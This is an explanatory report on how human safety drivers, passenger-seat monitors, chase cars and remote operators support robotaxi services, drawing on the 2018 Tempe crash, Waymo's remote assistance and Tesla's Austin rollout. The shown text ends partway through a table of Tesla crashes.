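# Safety drivers and remote operators in driverless vehicle services, and how companies disclose them

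## Who does what when a car drives itself

A driverless vehicle service, often called a robotaxi service, carries passengers in cars that software steers and brakes. Riders order a car by phone, and on many trips nobody is in the driver's seat. The companies still employ people to help the cars. Depending on the company and the city, an employee may sit behind the wheel, sit in the passenger seat, follow in another vehicle, or answer the car's requests from a desk in another state or country. Most arguments about how "driverless" these services are concern what that person can do and what happens to the car if the person does nothing.

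Alphabet's Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. It was open in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a plan to increase that fivefold in 14 months. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are also expanding (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*). Pony.ai, a Chinese operator that once tested in California, now runs its cars in China, according to a California State Assembly briefing paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*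 (2026).

### The driving task and the safe stop

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard maintained by the engineering society SAE International. Its central term is the driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task"), which covers steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time, so a dispatcher who sends a car to an address is not driving.

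An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform all of that task on a sustained basis. Cruise control that keeps a set distance while a human watches the road performs only part of the task, and automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so neither is an ADS. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, adopts these definitions almost word for word.

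No automated driving system (ADS) on sale today works everywhere. The maker designs each system for particular roads, areas, hours and weather, which are called its operational design domain. SAE International gives the example of a truck that hauls freight by day between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away, only on prescribed roads. These restrictions can reflect the technology's limits, but also business choices about revenue and risk.

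A car with an ADS may come to a city street where a road crew has closed one of the two lanes in its direction, with cones placed so untidily that even a human driver would need a second look to tell which lane is shut. Roadworks like these can be well within the system's operational design domain and still be more than it can handle. SAE International illustrates remote help with a car that cannot find a way around unannounced construction within its domain.

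When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car needs to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre that gets it there is called the "fallback". In the textbook case, the car pulls onto the shoulder, switches on its hazard lights and summons help. SAE International also allows the car to stop in its current path, depending on what has failed and where.

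Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society objected to that latitude (Stanford CIS, 2022). If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, then every system that reliably stops meets the definition, however badly its makers designed it. The center proposed distinguishing the stop a car can achieve from the stop people should expect of it. A car with a broken driveshaft, or one caught in a blizzard that has made the road impassable, may reasonably stop in a live lane, since no driver could do better. But if a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors and the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, the system has failed, even though stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do.

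In the cones example, nothing on the car has broken and human drivers are getting past, so a car that ends its trip in the open lane falls short of the Stanford standard but may still satisfy SAE International's. California's newest rules require companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", however an engineer would classify the stop. The term means a driverless car that stops in an active lane and cannot go on until a person retrieves it or drives it away.

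### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a human could). Disputes about robotaxis mostly concern Levels 2 through 4.

At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver watches the road and supervises throughout. The driver has to spot hazards such as traffic cones, because the system can fail to recognise some of them and may keep going.

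At level 3, an ADS performs the whole driving task. The person may look away but must stay ready to take over when alerted. When the ADS detects the cones and finds that it cannot proceed, it issues an alert and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel. If the person ignores the alert, the car may brake to a halt where it is. Some level 3 systems can reach the shoulder in good conditions, but their makers do not promise this in all conditions.

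At level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help whenever it needs to within its operational design domain. Anyone on board is a passenger and may be asleep. A person can still help complete the trip, because the ADS might stop safely at traffic cones, for example, and then stay there. According to AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, the ADS brings the car to a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed its design, and a remote person can then offer guidance without directly controlling the car.

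Two similar-looking cars can be at different SAE levels depending on how a remote operator helps them past an obstruction. The chair of SAE's committee told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that a car is level 3 if someone has to drive it remotely past the obstruction, and level 4 if someone only has to send it instructions that it carries out itself.

A system's automation level reflects what its manufacturer intends it to do. SAE International accepts that no complete set of tests could establish the level from outside, and it leaves the assignment to the manufacturer. A level 4 prototype is therefore still level 4 while a test driver supervises it and takes the wheel when necessary. Seeing someone in the driver's seat is not enough to conclude that a system is level 2. The "level 4" label also doesn't show that the system can already operate without that person.

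### Four places for a helper

The rest of this section assumes that the maker designed the car for level 4, and considers four positions a helper could be in when the car reaches the same cones.

A safety driver, whom California calls a test driver, sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take over at once. This is by far the most common way companies test. By the Assembly's count, 36 companies held a California permit to test with a driver in the seat, and six had received one to test without. When the car approaches a work zone marked with cones, the automated driving system (ADS) should detect the obstruction and choose a path. The safety driver has to notice the cones independently, because the ADS may have misread them, and judge within a second or two whether the chosen path is sound. Both can brake. If the safety driver does nothing, the ADS carries out its plan. A driver's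 inattention therefore goes unnoticed unless the plan is bad and the car drives into the work zone, which the driver could have prevented.

A front-seat monitor is an employee who sits in the passenger seat and can stop the car, or intervene in some other limited way, but has no wheel or pedals. The monitor can see obstacles such as traffic cones through the windscreen, but the automated driving system (ADS) still detects them, picks the path and does the ordinary braking. The monitor decides only whether to cut the manoeuvre short. SAE International describes a similar emergency stop lever for passengers. Once someone pulls it, the ADS either finds a safe place to pull over or stops in its path. A monitor can therefore stop the car during a wrong turn, possibly in a live lane, but cannot steer it around the cones. If the monitor does nothing, the car carries out the planned manoeuvre, just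 as it does with an inattentive safety driver.

Under SAE International's definitions, a "remote driver" is anyone away from the driving controls who performs part of the driving task, even if that person is inside the car. One example is someone in the back seat who holds down a key-fob button while a level 2 system parks, watches for hazards, and lets go if a dog runs out. A safety monitor in any seat is therefore doing part of the driving if the car relies on them to watch the road.

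When the helpers ride in a second vehicle, often called a chase car, the car ahead blocks much of their view of any cones in the road, and its brake lights may be their first sign of trouble. The automated driving system (ADS) detects the cones, decides what to do and brakes. The crew can influence any of this only if it has a radio link to the car. SAE International's definition of a remote driver includes someone within sight of the vehicle who can operate it over such a link. Without a link, a crew member can still walk up to the stopped car, get in and drive it around the cones within a minute or two, whereas a roadside team might have to cross the city. If the crew does nothing, the car waits at the cones or takes the path the ADS has chosen.

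Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car approaching a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The automated driving system (ADS) sends a human agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent can look at live feeds from the exterior cameras, study a 3D picture of what the car's sensors detect, and rewind the video. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps working on the problem and may solve it before the agent replies if the traffic shifts. The agent may answer by naming a lane or, in the hardest cases, proposing a path. The ADS weighs the answer against what it is sensing and does all of the steering and braking. If no usable answer comes, the car may stay where it is until a roadside crew collects it. Waymo calls this help "advice", and the industry calls it "remote assistance". Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car themselves at low speed, which is a different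 job with different risks.

An actual encounter with cones went less smoothly than the company's description suggests. In Arizona in May 2021, a Waymo van carrying a passenger named Johnson got stuck at a coned-off lane. Engadget's *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van that was confused* reports that Waymo attributed the problem to incorrect guidance from its remote team. The van drove off just as the roadside crew arrived, then came upon more cones and called for help again. It tried to leave once more before a human driver got in and took Johnson to the destination. Waymo said the van had operated safely until the crew got there, and nothing in the account contradicts that. But remote staff can still leave a passenger stuck in the road by giving wrong advice, even if they only advise the car.

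The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 shows how slow remote responses can hold up driverless cars. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stanford CIS quotes Waymo's acknowledgement that the backlog delayed responses in some cases, and points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Each car may have been right to stop and wait, but a few dozen doing so on the same streets cause a traffic jam, and a definition that considers one vehicle at a time is of little help with that problem.

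### Why disclosure is in dispute

Riders can see who is in the front seats, but a following car looks like any other traffic, and they cannot see remote operators in another city. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, called the remote workforce "largely unknown to the public". Markey is a critic of the companies and wants federal rules for remote staff, so his office's wording deserves some caution. The report's main finding is harder to discount. All seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, declined to say how often remote staff step in.

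Regulators have also had trouble seeing when driverless cars get human help. According to the California Assembly's briefing, the state's motor vehicle department learned of cars stranded in traffic only from social media and news reports. Those gaps are part of the reason for the new requirement to report immobilized cars.

Markey's office and the companies disagree about what the frequency of requests for advice would prove. Markey's office argues that a car that often needs advice is less autonomous than its maker claims, even if no one outside the car ever operates the brakes. The companies answer that the ADS performs the whole driving task and will reject unsafe suggestions, and by SAE International's definitions a car that takes advice can be level 4. A bare count would also need careful interpretation, because it would combine confirmations the car turned out not to need with errors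 like the wrong answer that left Johnson's van among the cones. That seems a better reason to publish the count with some detail about the requests than to publish nothing.

Investors care about remote agents as a payroll expense. Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At that ratio, its planned fleet of 20,000 would need around 470 agents on duty at once. The number could be far smaller if the software improves, or larger if Waymo moves into harder cities and worse weather. Knowing how often the cars request help today would make it easier to judge which is likelier.

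## Safety drivers and front-seat monitors

Under California's 2026 rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a safety driver must be licensed, watch the road, be able to take over immediately, and sit inside the vehicle where a person can perform the whole driving task. An employee on the passenger side does not qualify, regardless of which buttons they can reach. A company that wants to test with only such an employee on board needs the state's driverless permit.

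The company must certify that each test driver has held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. A drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years disqualifies a driver. Training must include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

Most of these requirements concern competence, which a company can check before the first shift and which is easier to certify than attention. The rules require the driver to stay aware or monitor actively, but the sections on test drivers do not require a second person in the car or a camera on the driver's face, and they limit working hours only for heavy trucks.

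### A stop button instead of a wheel

When Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* called the monitor's role unclear. Much of what outsiders know about the controls comes from riders' videos. Electrek (2025), a news site often harsh on Tesla, described monitors with "their fingers on a kill switch".

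In one ride reported by Futurism, the car was pulling over to drop off its passenger while a UPS truck reversed into the same spot. The monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen, and the car stopped in time. The passenger door may also have a stop control. Torque News describes a video in which a Tesla supporter suggests that monitors keep a finger over a button on the door because it secretly stops the car. He was sitting in his own Model Y in his driveway, so the video cannot confirm this.

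When a truck reverses into the car's path, stopping is the right response, and a monitor with a finger already on the stop button may be about as quick as a driver with a foot over the brake. The monitor is at a disadvantage mainly when stopping is the wrong response. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reproduces a post saying that, during the launch week, a car signalled a left turn, abandoned it halfway and drove into an oncoming lane. A safety driver could have steered back, whereas a monitor who pressed stop would have left the car in front of oncoming traffic.

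At railway crossings, too, a stop command before the tracks would prevent a collision, but the same command two seconds later could cause one by stopping the car on the tracks. Fortune (2025) reported a near miss in which a car drove towards an oncoming train. Elias Martinez, who hosts a site that tracks the performance of Tesla's software, took it as proof that the cars still needed monitors.

The monitor also has less room for error at higher speeds. A car braking at 0.92 g, the rate police measured for the Volvo in the Tempe crash described below, needs about 33 feet to stop from 30 mph. If the monitor takes one second to notice the hazard and press the button, the car covers another 44 feet first, so it can't stop in time for anything that appears less than about 77 feet ahead. At 65 mph the total is roughly 250 feet, and the car ends up stopped in a highway lane.

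Tesla's practice is consistent with this calculation. According to Electrek, the company moved its monitors into the driver's seat when the Austin service began using highways in September 2025. Electrek had called the passenger-seat arrangement "purely for optics" but acknowledged that it added little risk while the cars kept to slower streets. In spring 2026, most of Tesla's roughly 50 Austin cars still had someone in the passenger seat, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*.

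Taking over after a stop is also awkward. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a ride in which the car could not manage a left turn into a parking lot. In light traffic, the monitor got out in the middle of the road, walked round to the driver's seat and made the turn by hand. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so changing seats would not help. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes a Stop button between the ceiling lights that any rider can press. Pressing it signals the car to pull over at once, ends the ride and connects the rider to support staff.

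### Why watching is hard

Safety drivers and monitors spend nearly all their time watching a car drive correctly. People who supervise a reliable machine usually stop checking it closely enough, which researchers call "automation complacency". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reviewed the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

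Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency in a 1993 simulation where people monitored several industrial systems at once. Metzger and Parasuraman found it among air traffic controllers in 2001. The NTSB had already found it in the grounding of a passenger ship, and later found it in crashes of cars with level 2 systems. Complacency is weaker when the task is simple, and it also depends on how often the machine fails. Davies and Parasuraman reported in 1982 that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare.

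Better software makes safety drivers worse supervisors, which complicates testing. In a hypothetical example, if an ADS makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the safety driver misses one in 100, one error goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If engineers then reduce the software's errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver becomes less attentive and misses one in ten, one error still goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. The two effects may not cancel exactly in practice, but a company that counts only the software's improvement will overestimate how much safer its tests have become.

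The safety driver in the Tempe crash had completed the 11.2-mile route, a loop, 73 times with the ADS engaged, a little over 800 miles. If the ADS made one dangerous error per 10,000 miles, a driver would complete the loop nearly 900 times, on average, between emergencies. Uber's procedures required drivers to hover their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake the whole time.

Gitlin (2025), in *Tesla safety driver falls asleep during passenger's robotaxi ride*, reported that a passenger in San Francisco posted a video in November 2025 of a Tesla safety driver sleeping at the wheel. One video doesn't show how often this happens, but Uber's records give a partial count of another lapse, phone use. The NTSB found that Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. The true number was probably higher, because managers seldom looked at the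 in-car video unless someone had reported a problem. Uber's policy was to dismiss drivers for phone use, but it fired nine of the 18 and retrained the rest.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvo XC90s was on its second lap of the Tempe loop. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, alone in the car. The automated driving system was driving at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's logs and its inward-facing camera.

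| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at 44 mph, nothing detected yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle", outside the car's path | Looking down |
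| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", directly in the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; an alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages, at 39 mph | Takes the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software mishandled their data. It predicted an object's path partly from where the object had been, but discarded that history whenever the object's label changed. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a stationary object that had just appeared. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could extrapolate such a person's path only if it consistently labelled them a pedestrian, and it never labelled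 Herzberg as one.

Uber had also restricted the ADS's use of the brakes. If avoiding a crash called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for applying the brakes very abruptly, the ADS did nothing for one second. The pause gave it time to check for a false alarm and the driver time to step in, but the ADS did not sound an alert when the pause began. If the crash was still avoidable after that second, the ADS braked up to its limit. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

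The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the pause began. Based on the logged speeds, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39 if it had immediately braked at 0.71 g. But Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been around 35 mph. After the crash, the company removed the pause and quadrupled the build-up limit.

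Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever the ADS was engaged. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Uber later solved both problems, and cars that returned to the road in December 2018 ran with Volvo's system active. The NTSB criticized Uber for removing one safeguard after another until almost everything depended on the safety driver. It did not object to the pause on technical grounds, since a system in development will raise false alarms.

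The safety driver had time to prevent the crash. The agency's investigators found a clear line of sight and adequate street lighting. They took into account that drivers seldom scan the far side of a road while rounding a bend, and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The car would have stopped before reaching Herzberg if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend.

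Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log has no input from her near the time of the crash. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her personal phone.

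Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried a second employee in the passenger seat, who noted unusual events on a laptop. The company then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, gave both jobs to the driver, and used the spare staff to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the change came less than five months before the crash and that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, used two people per car. The NTSB regarded the second employee as another pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver, although watching for pedestrians was not part of that person's job. Vasquez probably would not have streamed a show for 40 minutes next to a colleague. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and added a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

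### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. It also cited Arizona's light supervision of testing. The agency's findings do not assign legal fault.

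Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In September 2020 they announced a charge of negligent homicide against Vasquez, who pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Safety advocates objected from the start that the case left out the employer and the designers of the vehicle, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. MIT Technology Review presented her argument that safety drivers have little say over the design of the system they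 supervise, so regulators should ask whether the role itself is reasonable.

Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the grand jury had compared her with the driver of an ordinary car when it should have compared her with another person monitoring an automated one. They also alleged that Uber had steered the police investigation towards her.

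In *Death By Uber 1*, Green reaches a similar view from human-factors research. He points out that the car's alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late to respond to. He also argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by documenting how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor as the cause.

The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. This argument has considerable merit. She had three weeks of training, which covered jaywalkers, and she knew that Uber banned phones. Streaming a show is a choice, while a mind can wander involuntarily. Green's charge of contradiction is also too strong, because the cause of a crash can be a person's failure and still be predictable. If a company puts hundreds of people alone in cars that almost never need them, some will look at their phones, but that predictability does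 not excuse any of them.

Vasquez's responsibility for the crash depends partly on how unusual her conduct was. If most of Uber's solo drivers looked away from the road a third of the time, the job was badly designed and she was unlucky to be the one on shift. If hardly any did, her own choices explain much more. Uber had put inward-facing cameras in the cars to record this behavior, but it rarely reviewed the video. That seems a serious failing in itself, and a reason to distrust any account that holds her solely responsible.

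### What a supervised record proves

Before Herzberg's death, Uber's crash record looked reassuring. From September 2016 its cars had 37 crashes and incidents with the ADS engaged, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Vandals caused two more. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard. In the other, it hit a parked car after the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles if each run covered the full loop.

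Safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the ADS was engaged. The software was poorly equipped to handle jaywalkers, yet no earlier incident on the list involved a collision with one. The software may have labelled the earlier jaywalkers correctly, the timing may have been lucky, or drivers may have braked. A crash count cannot show which explanation is right, because it measures the software and the driver together. A company that plans to remove the driver needs to know how the software performs alone.

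Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles without a crash, and its safety drivers take over once every 10,000 miles, or 100 times. If one takeover in ten prevented a crash, the fleet would have had ten crashes with nobody at the wheel. If one in 100 did, it would have had one crash, and if half did, 50. The crash record is the same in all three cases. Takeovers can also cause crashes, as with Uber's parked car, so an accurate estimate of the safety drivers' effect has to subtract those.

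California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can apply to test ordinary cars without one. Over that distance, the fleet in the example would average five takeovers and 0.5 crashes prevented by a takeover. There is about a 60% chance that none of its takeovers would have prevented a crash, and its record would then look perfect even on close inspection. A crash-free record over 50,000 miles is weak evidence of safety, because a car that crashed every 16,700 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of achieving one. The California DMV also requires an assessment of the test data and a structured safety argument, so the mileage is only a minimum and could not sensibly be enough by itself.

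Driving errors are somewhat easier to see in miles driven with a front-seat monitor than in miles driven with a safety driver, because errors that a safety driver would have quietly corrected are more likely to end in a visible stop or a crash. The extra information therefore comes with more risk to the public.

Companies also have to decide whether to attribute a crash to the ADS when a person takes over just before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so the ADS was technically off at impact. A count of only crashes with the ADS engaged would have excluded this fatal crash. Counting rules therefore include crashes within some period after the system disengages. In 2026 Senator Markey's office asked the federal regulator whether it had evaluated Tesla's use of a five-second window in its published figures for its driver-assistance software. The federal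 crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds.

Engineers estimate the crashes that safety drivers prevented by replaying takeovers in a simulator. They load the recorded scene, remove the driver's steering and braking, and let the ADS continue from the moment of the takeover. If the simulated car hits something, the takeover prevented a crash, and the simulated speed roughly indicates how severe it would have been. Sorting the takeovers helps engineers decide which ones to simulate. Uber's tablet gave the driver ten seconds after a takeover to press one of two icons, "Critical" for a possible hazard or "Autonomy" for odd but harmless behaviour.

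A simulation has to assume how other people would have behaved, because the recording shows them reacting to a car that a human had taken over. The Tempe investigation shows how much the result can depend on that assumption. Volvo simulated the crash with its factory braking switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 misses, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear. Volvo had assumed ideal sensors and that she kept walking in a straight line at a constant pace. Herzberg actually turned to look at the car about a second before impact, and if she had frozen, some of those misses might have become collisions. Volvo's general conclusion has better support, since Thatcham Research, a British research group, drove a real XC90 at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either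 avoided it or slowed sharply.

Uber also replayed the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber had spent the six months since the crash changing how the software handled people who cross mid-block, so passing this test was close to the minimum one would expect. Replaying a known crash also cannot reveal unfamiliar kinds of failure. Both companies had a stake in the result, which is a reason to have outsiders check the assumptions.

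Replays also require a takeover. On her first lap that evening, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She did not intervene, so Uber had no takeover to replay.

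## Following cars and the removal of the safety driver

Supervised driving and simulated replays cannot fully show how a car behaves when nobody is there to catch its mistakes, so a company eventually has to remove the safety driver. A following car makes that step less abrupt by keeping staff nearby.

Having a car follow each robotaxi is too expensive to last. It requires at least one worker's wage plus a vehicle that earns no fares, whereas a front-seat monitor costs only one wage.

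### What the crew behind can and cannot do

A crew in a following car can see if the robotaxi drifts across a lane line or forces a cyclist to brake. The robotaxi's own log is a poor substitute because it records how the software interpreted the scene, which can be wrong. In Tempe, Uber's software at one point classified Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian its test car killed in 2018, as a vehicle.

The crew can also protect a robotaxi that halts in a live lane by stopping behind it with hazard lights on, so that the following car is the one at risk of a rear-end collision. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to research that the California State Assembly cites. Because other drivers have little chance to cause this most common kind of crash when a company car is directly behind the robotaxi, a clean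 record over escorted miles is weaker evidence of safety than the same record over unescorted miles.

Tesla's Cybercab went into service in September 2026 without permanently attached manual controls, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Without those controls, a crew could not get into a stuck Cybercab and drive it away unless they had a detachable controller. Otherwise they would need a remote driver or a tow truck.

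Preventing a crash is much harder from a following car than from the front seat of the driverless car. At 30 mph, a car that keeps a two-second gap is 88 feet back. Even if its crew can send a stop command by radio, they react no faster than a front-seat monitor, have a worse view and must wait for the signal to arrive. The driver of the following car also has to watch the road for both vehicles, unless a colleague monitors the driverless car.

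A crew in a following car is doing part of the driving, as an onboard monitor does, if it watches the road for the robotaxi and can stop it by radio, but not if it only films the robotaxi and retrieves it when it gets stuck. The two arrangements look the same from the pavement, and a rider facing forward in the back seat may not notice the following car in either case.

### Arizona, 2019 and 2020

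Waymo began carrying a few hundred selected customers near Phoenix without safety drivers in the summer of 2019, according to TTNews' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. It introduced these cars gradually, alongside cars that had safety drivers. According to Waymo (2020), 5–10% of its rides in 2020 were driverless before it opened the driverless service to the public that October.

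The evidence that other cars followed the vans on Waymo's early rides is weak. The riders were best placed to notice a following car, but they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Waymo also kept roadside crews in the area, and a crew van parked nearby is easy to mistake for an escort. These rides are therefore a weak precedent for what Tesla did in Austin.

### Austin, 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, six months after Tesla opened its Austin service with monitors on board, motorists saw its cars driving with nobody inside, and the company confirmed that it was testing them, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026). On January 22, 2026, chief executive Elon Musk announced on X that Tesla had begun robotaxi drives with "no safety monitor in the car". Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI software, wrote that Tesla would start with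 a few unsupervised cars mixed in with the rest of the fleet. Tesla's shares rose as much as 4% that afternoon, while Uber's and Lyft's fell more than 3% before partly recovering, according to TTNews (2026).

The same day, Tesla enthusiast Joe Tegtmeyer posted video of two of these robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind. He guessed that the second car was there for validation. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) concluded that Tesla had moved the monitors into the trailing cars, ready to intervene. The video shows that cars were following, but not what equipment their crews had or whether they could have intervened.

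The better evidence for following cars comes from Musk himself. On an earnings call on January 28, he told investors that as of "maybe yesterday or so" Tesla no longer had "a chase car or anything like that" in Austin, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). This confirmed that there had been following cars, which his announcement six days earlier had not mentioned. His claim that they were gone is less reliable, since he hedged it and had an interest in investors believing it. If he was right, the cars followed paying riders for less than a week. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, had expected them to stay for as long as the software still needed human help.

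Tesla took much longer to remove the safety monitors from the rest of the fleet. On the same call, Musk mentioned 500 robotaxis, but that figure included the San Francisco area, where the cars carry safety drivers, and Fortune (2026) noted that the number of unsupervised rides was unclear. By mid-February, Tesla had reported 14 Austin crashes to the federal agency, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News (2026). Most of the Austin cars still had a monitor in the spring.

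Dallas and Houston followed in April. In June, Robotaxi Tracker, an independent site that combines public sightings with official records, counted about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Service opened in Miami in early July and in Orlando and Tampa on July 21.

Tesla's Robotaxi service in Austin did not appear to be running entirely without monitors until August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. The evidence was two weeks of observations by Robotaxi Tracker, whose founder had described them to The Verge, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). These observations are decent evidence, though volunteers can miss a car.

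*Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by then the tracker listed 143 Teslas in Austin, 25 in Houston, 22 in Dallas and six in Florida. The jump from 16 active cars in June probably reflects a difference in counting as well as growth, because a car can stay on the list while it is off the road. Texas had 181 Teslas registered under its autonomous vehicle permit, close to the tracker's total for the state. On September 3, Tesla added a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how the company had certified them. The Texas Tribune (2026), also using the tracker's figures, put the unsupervised fleet at more than 200 cars in six cities that month.

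### "Zero notable incidents"

On July 22, Elluswamy told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" and that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

Tesla's term "notable" sets a higher threshold than the federal reporting rule. Companies must report a crash involving an automated driving system (ADS) to NHTSA if it caused property damage or injury, so a scraped bumper is enough. An investor could take "notable" to mean that nobody was hurt or that the software was never at fault, which are different claims.

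The remark about stationary cars is easier to check because Tesla's crash reports describe what happened, though Tesla redacted those descriptions until May 2026. Electrek and Alvarez between them describe six crashes in May and June.

| Month and city | What happened | Did someone else hit a stationary Tesla? |
|---|---|---|
| May, Austin | A construction truck stopped abruptly ahead of the Tesla, then reversed into it | Probably |
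| May, Dallas | The Tesla turned into a parking lot at 5 mph and hit a metal chain across the entrance | No |
| May, Houston | A remote operator was moving the Tesla out of a dead end and hit a tree stump at 2 mph | No |
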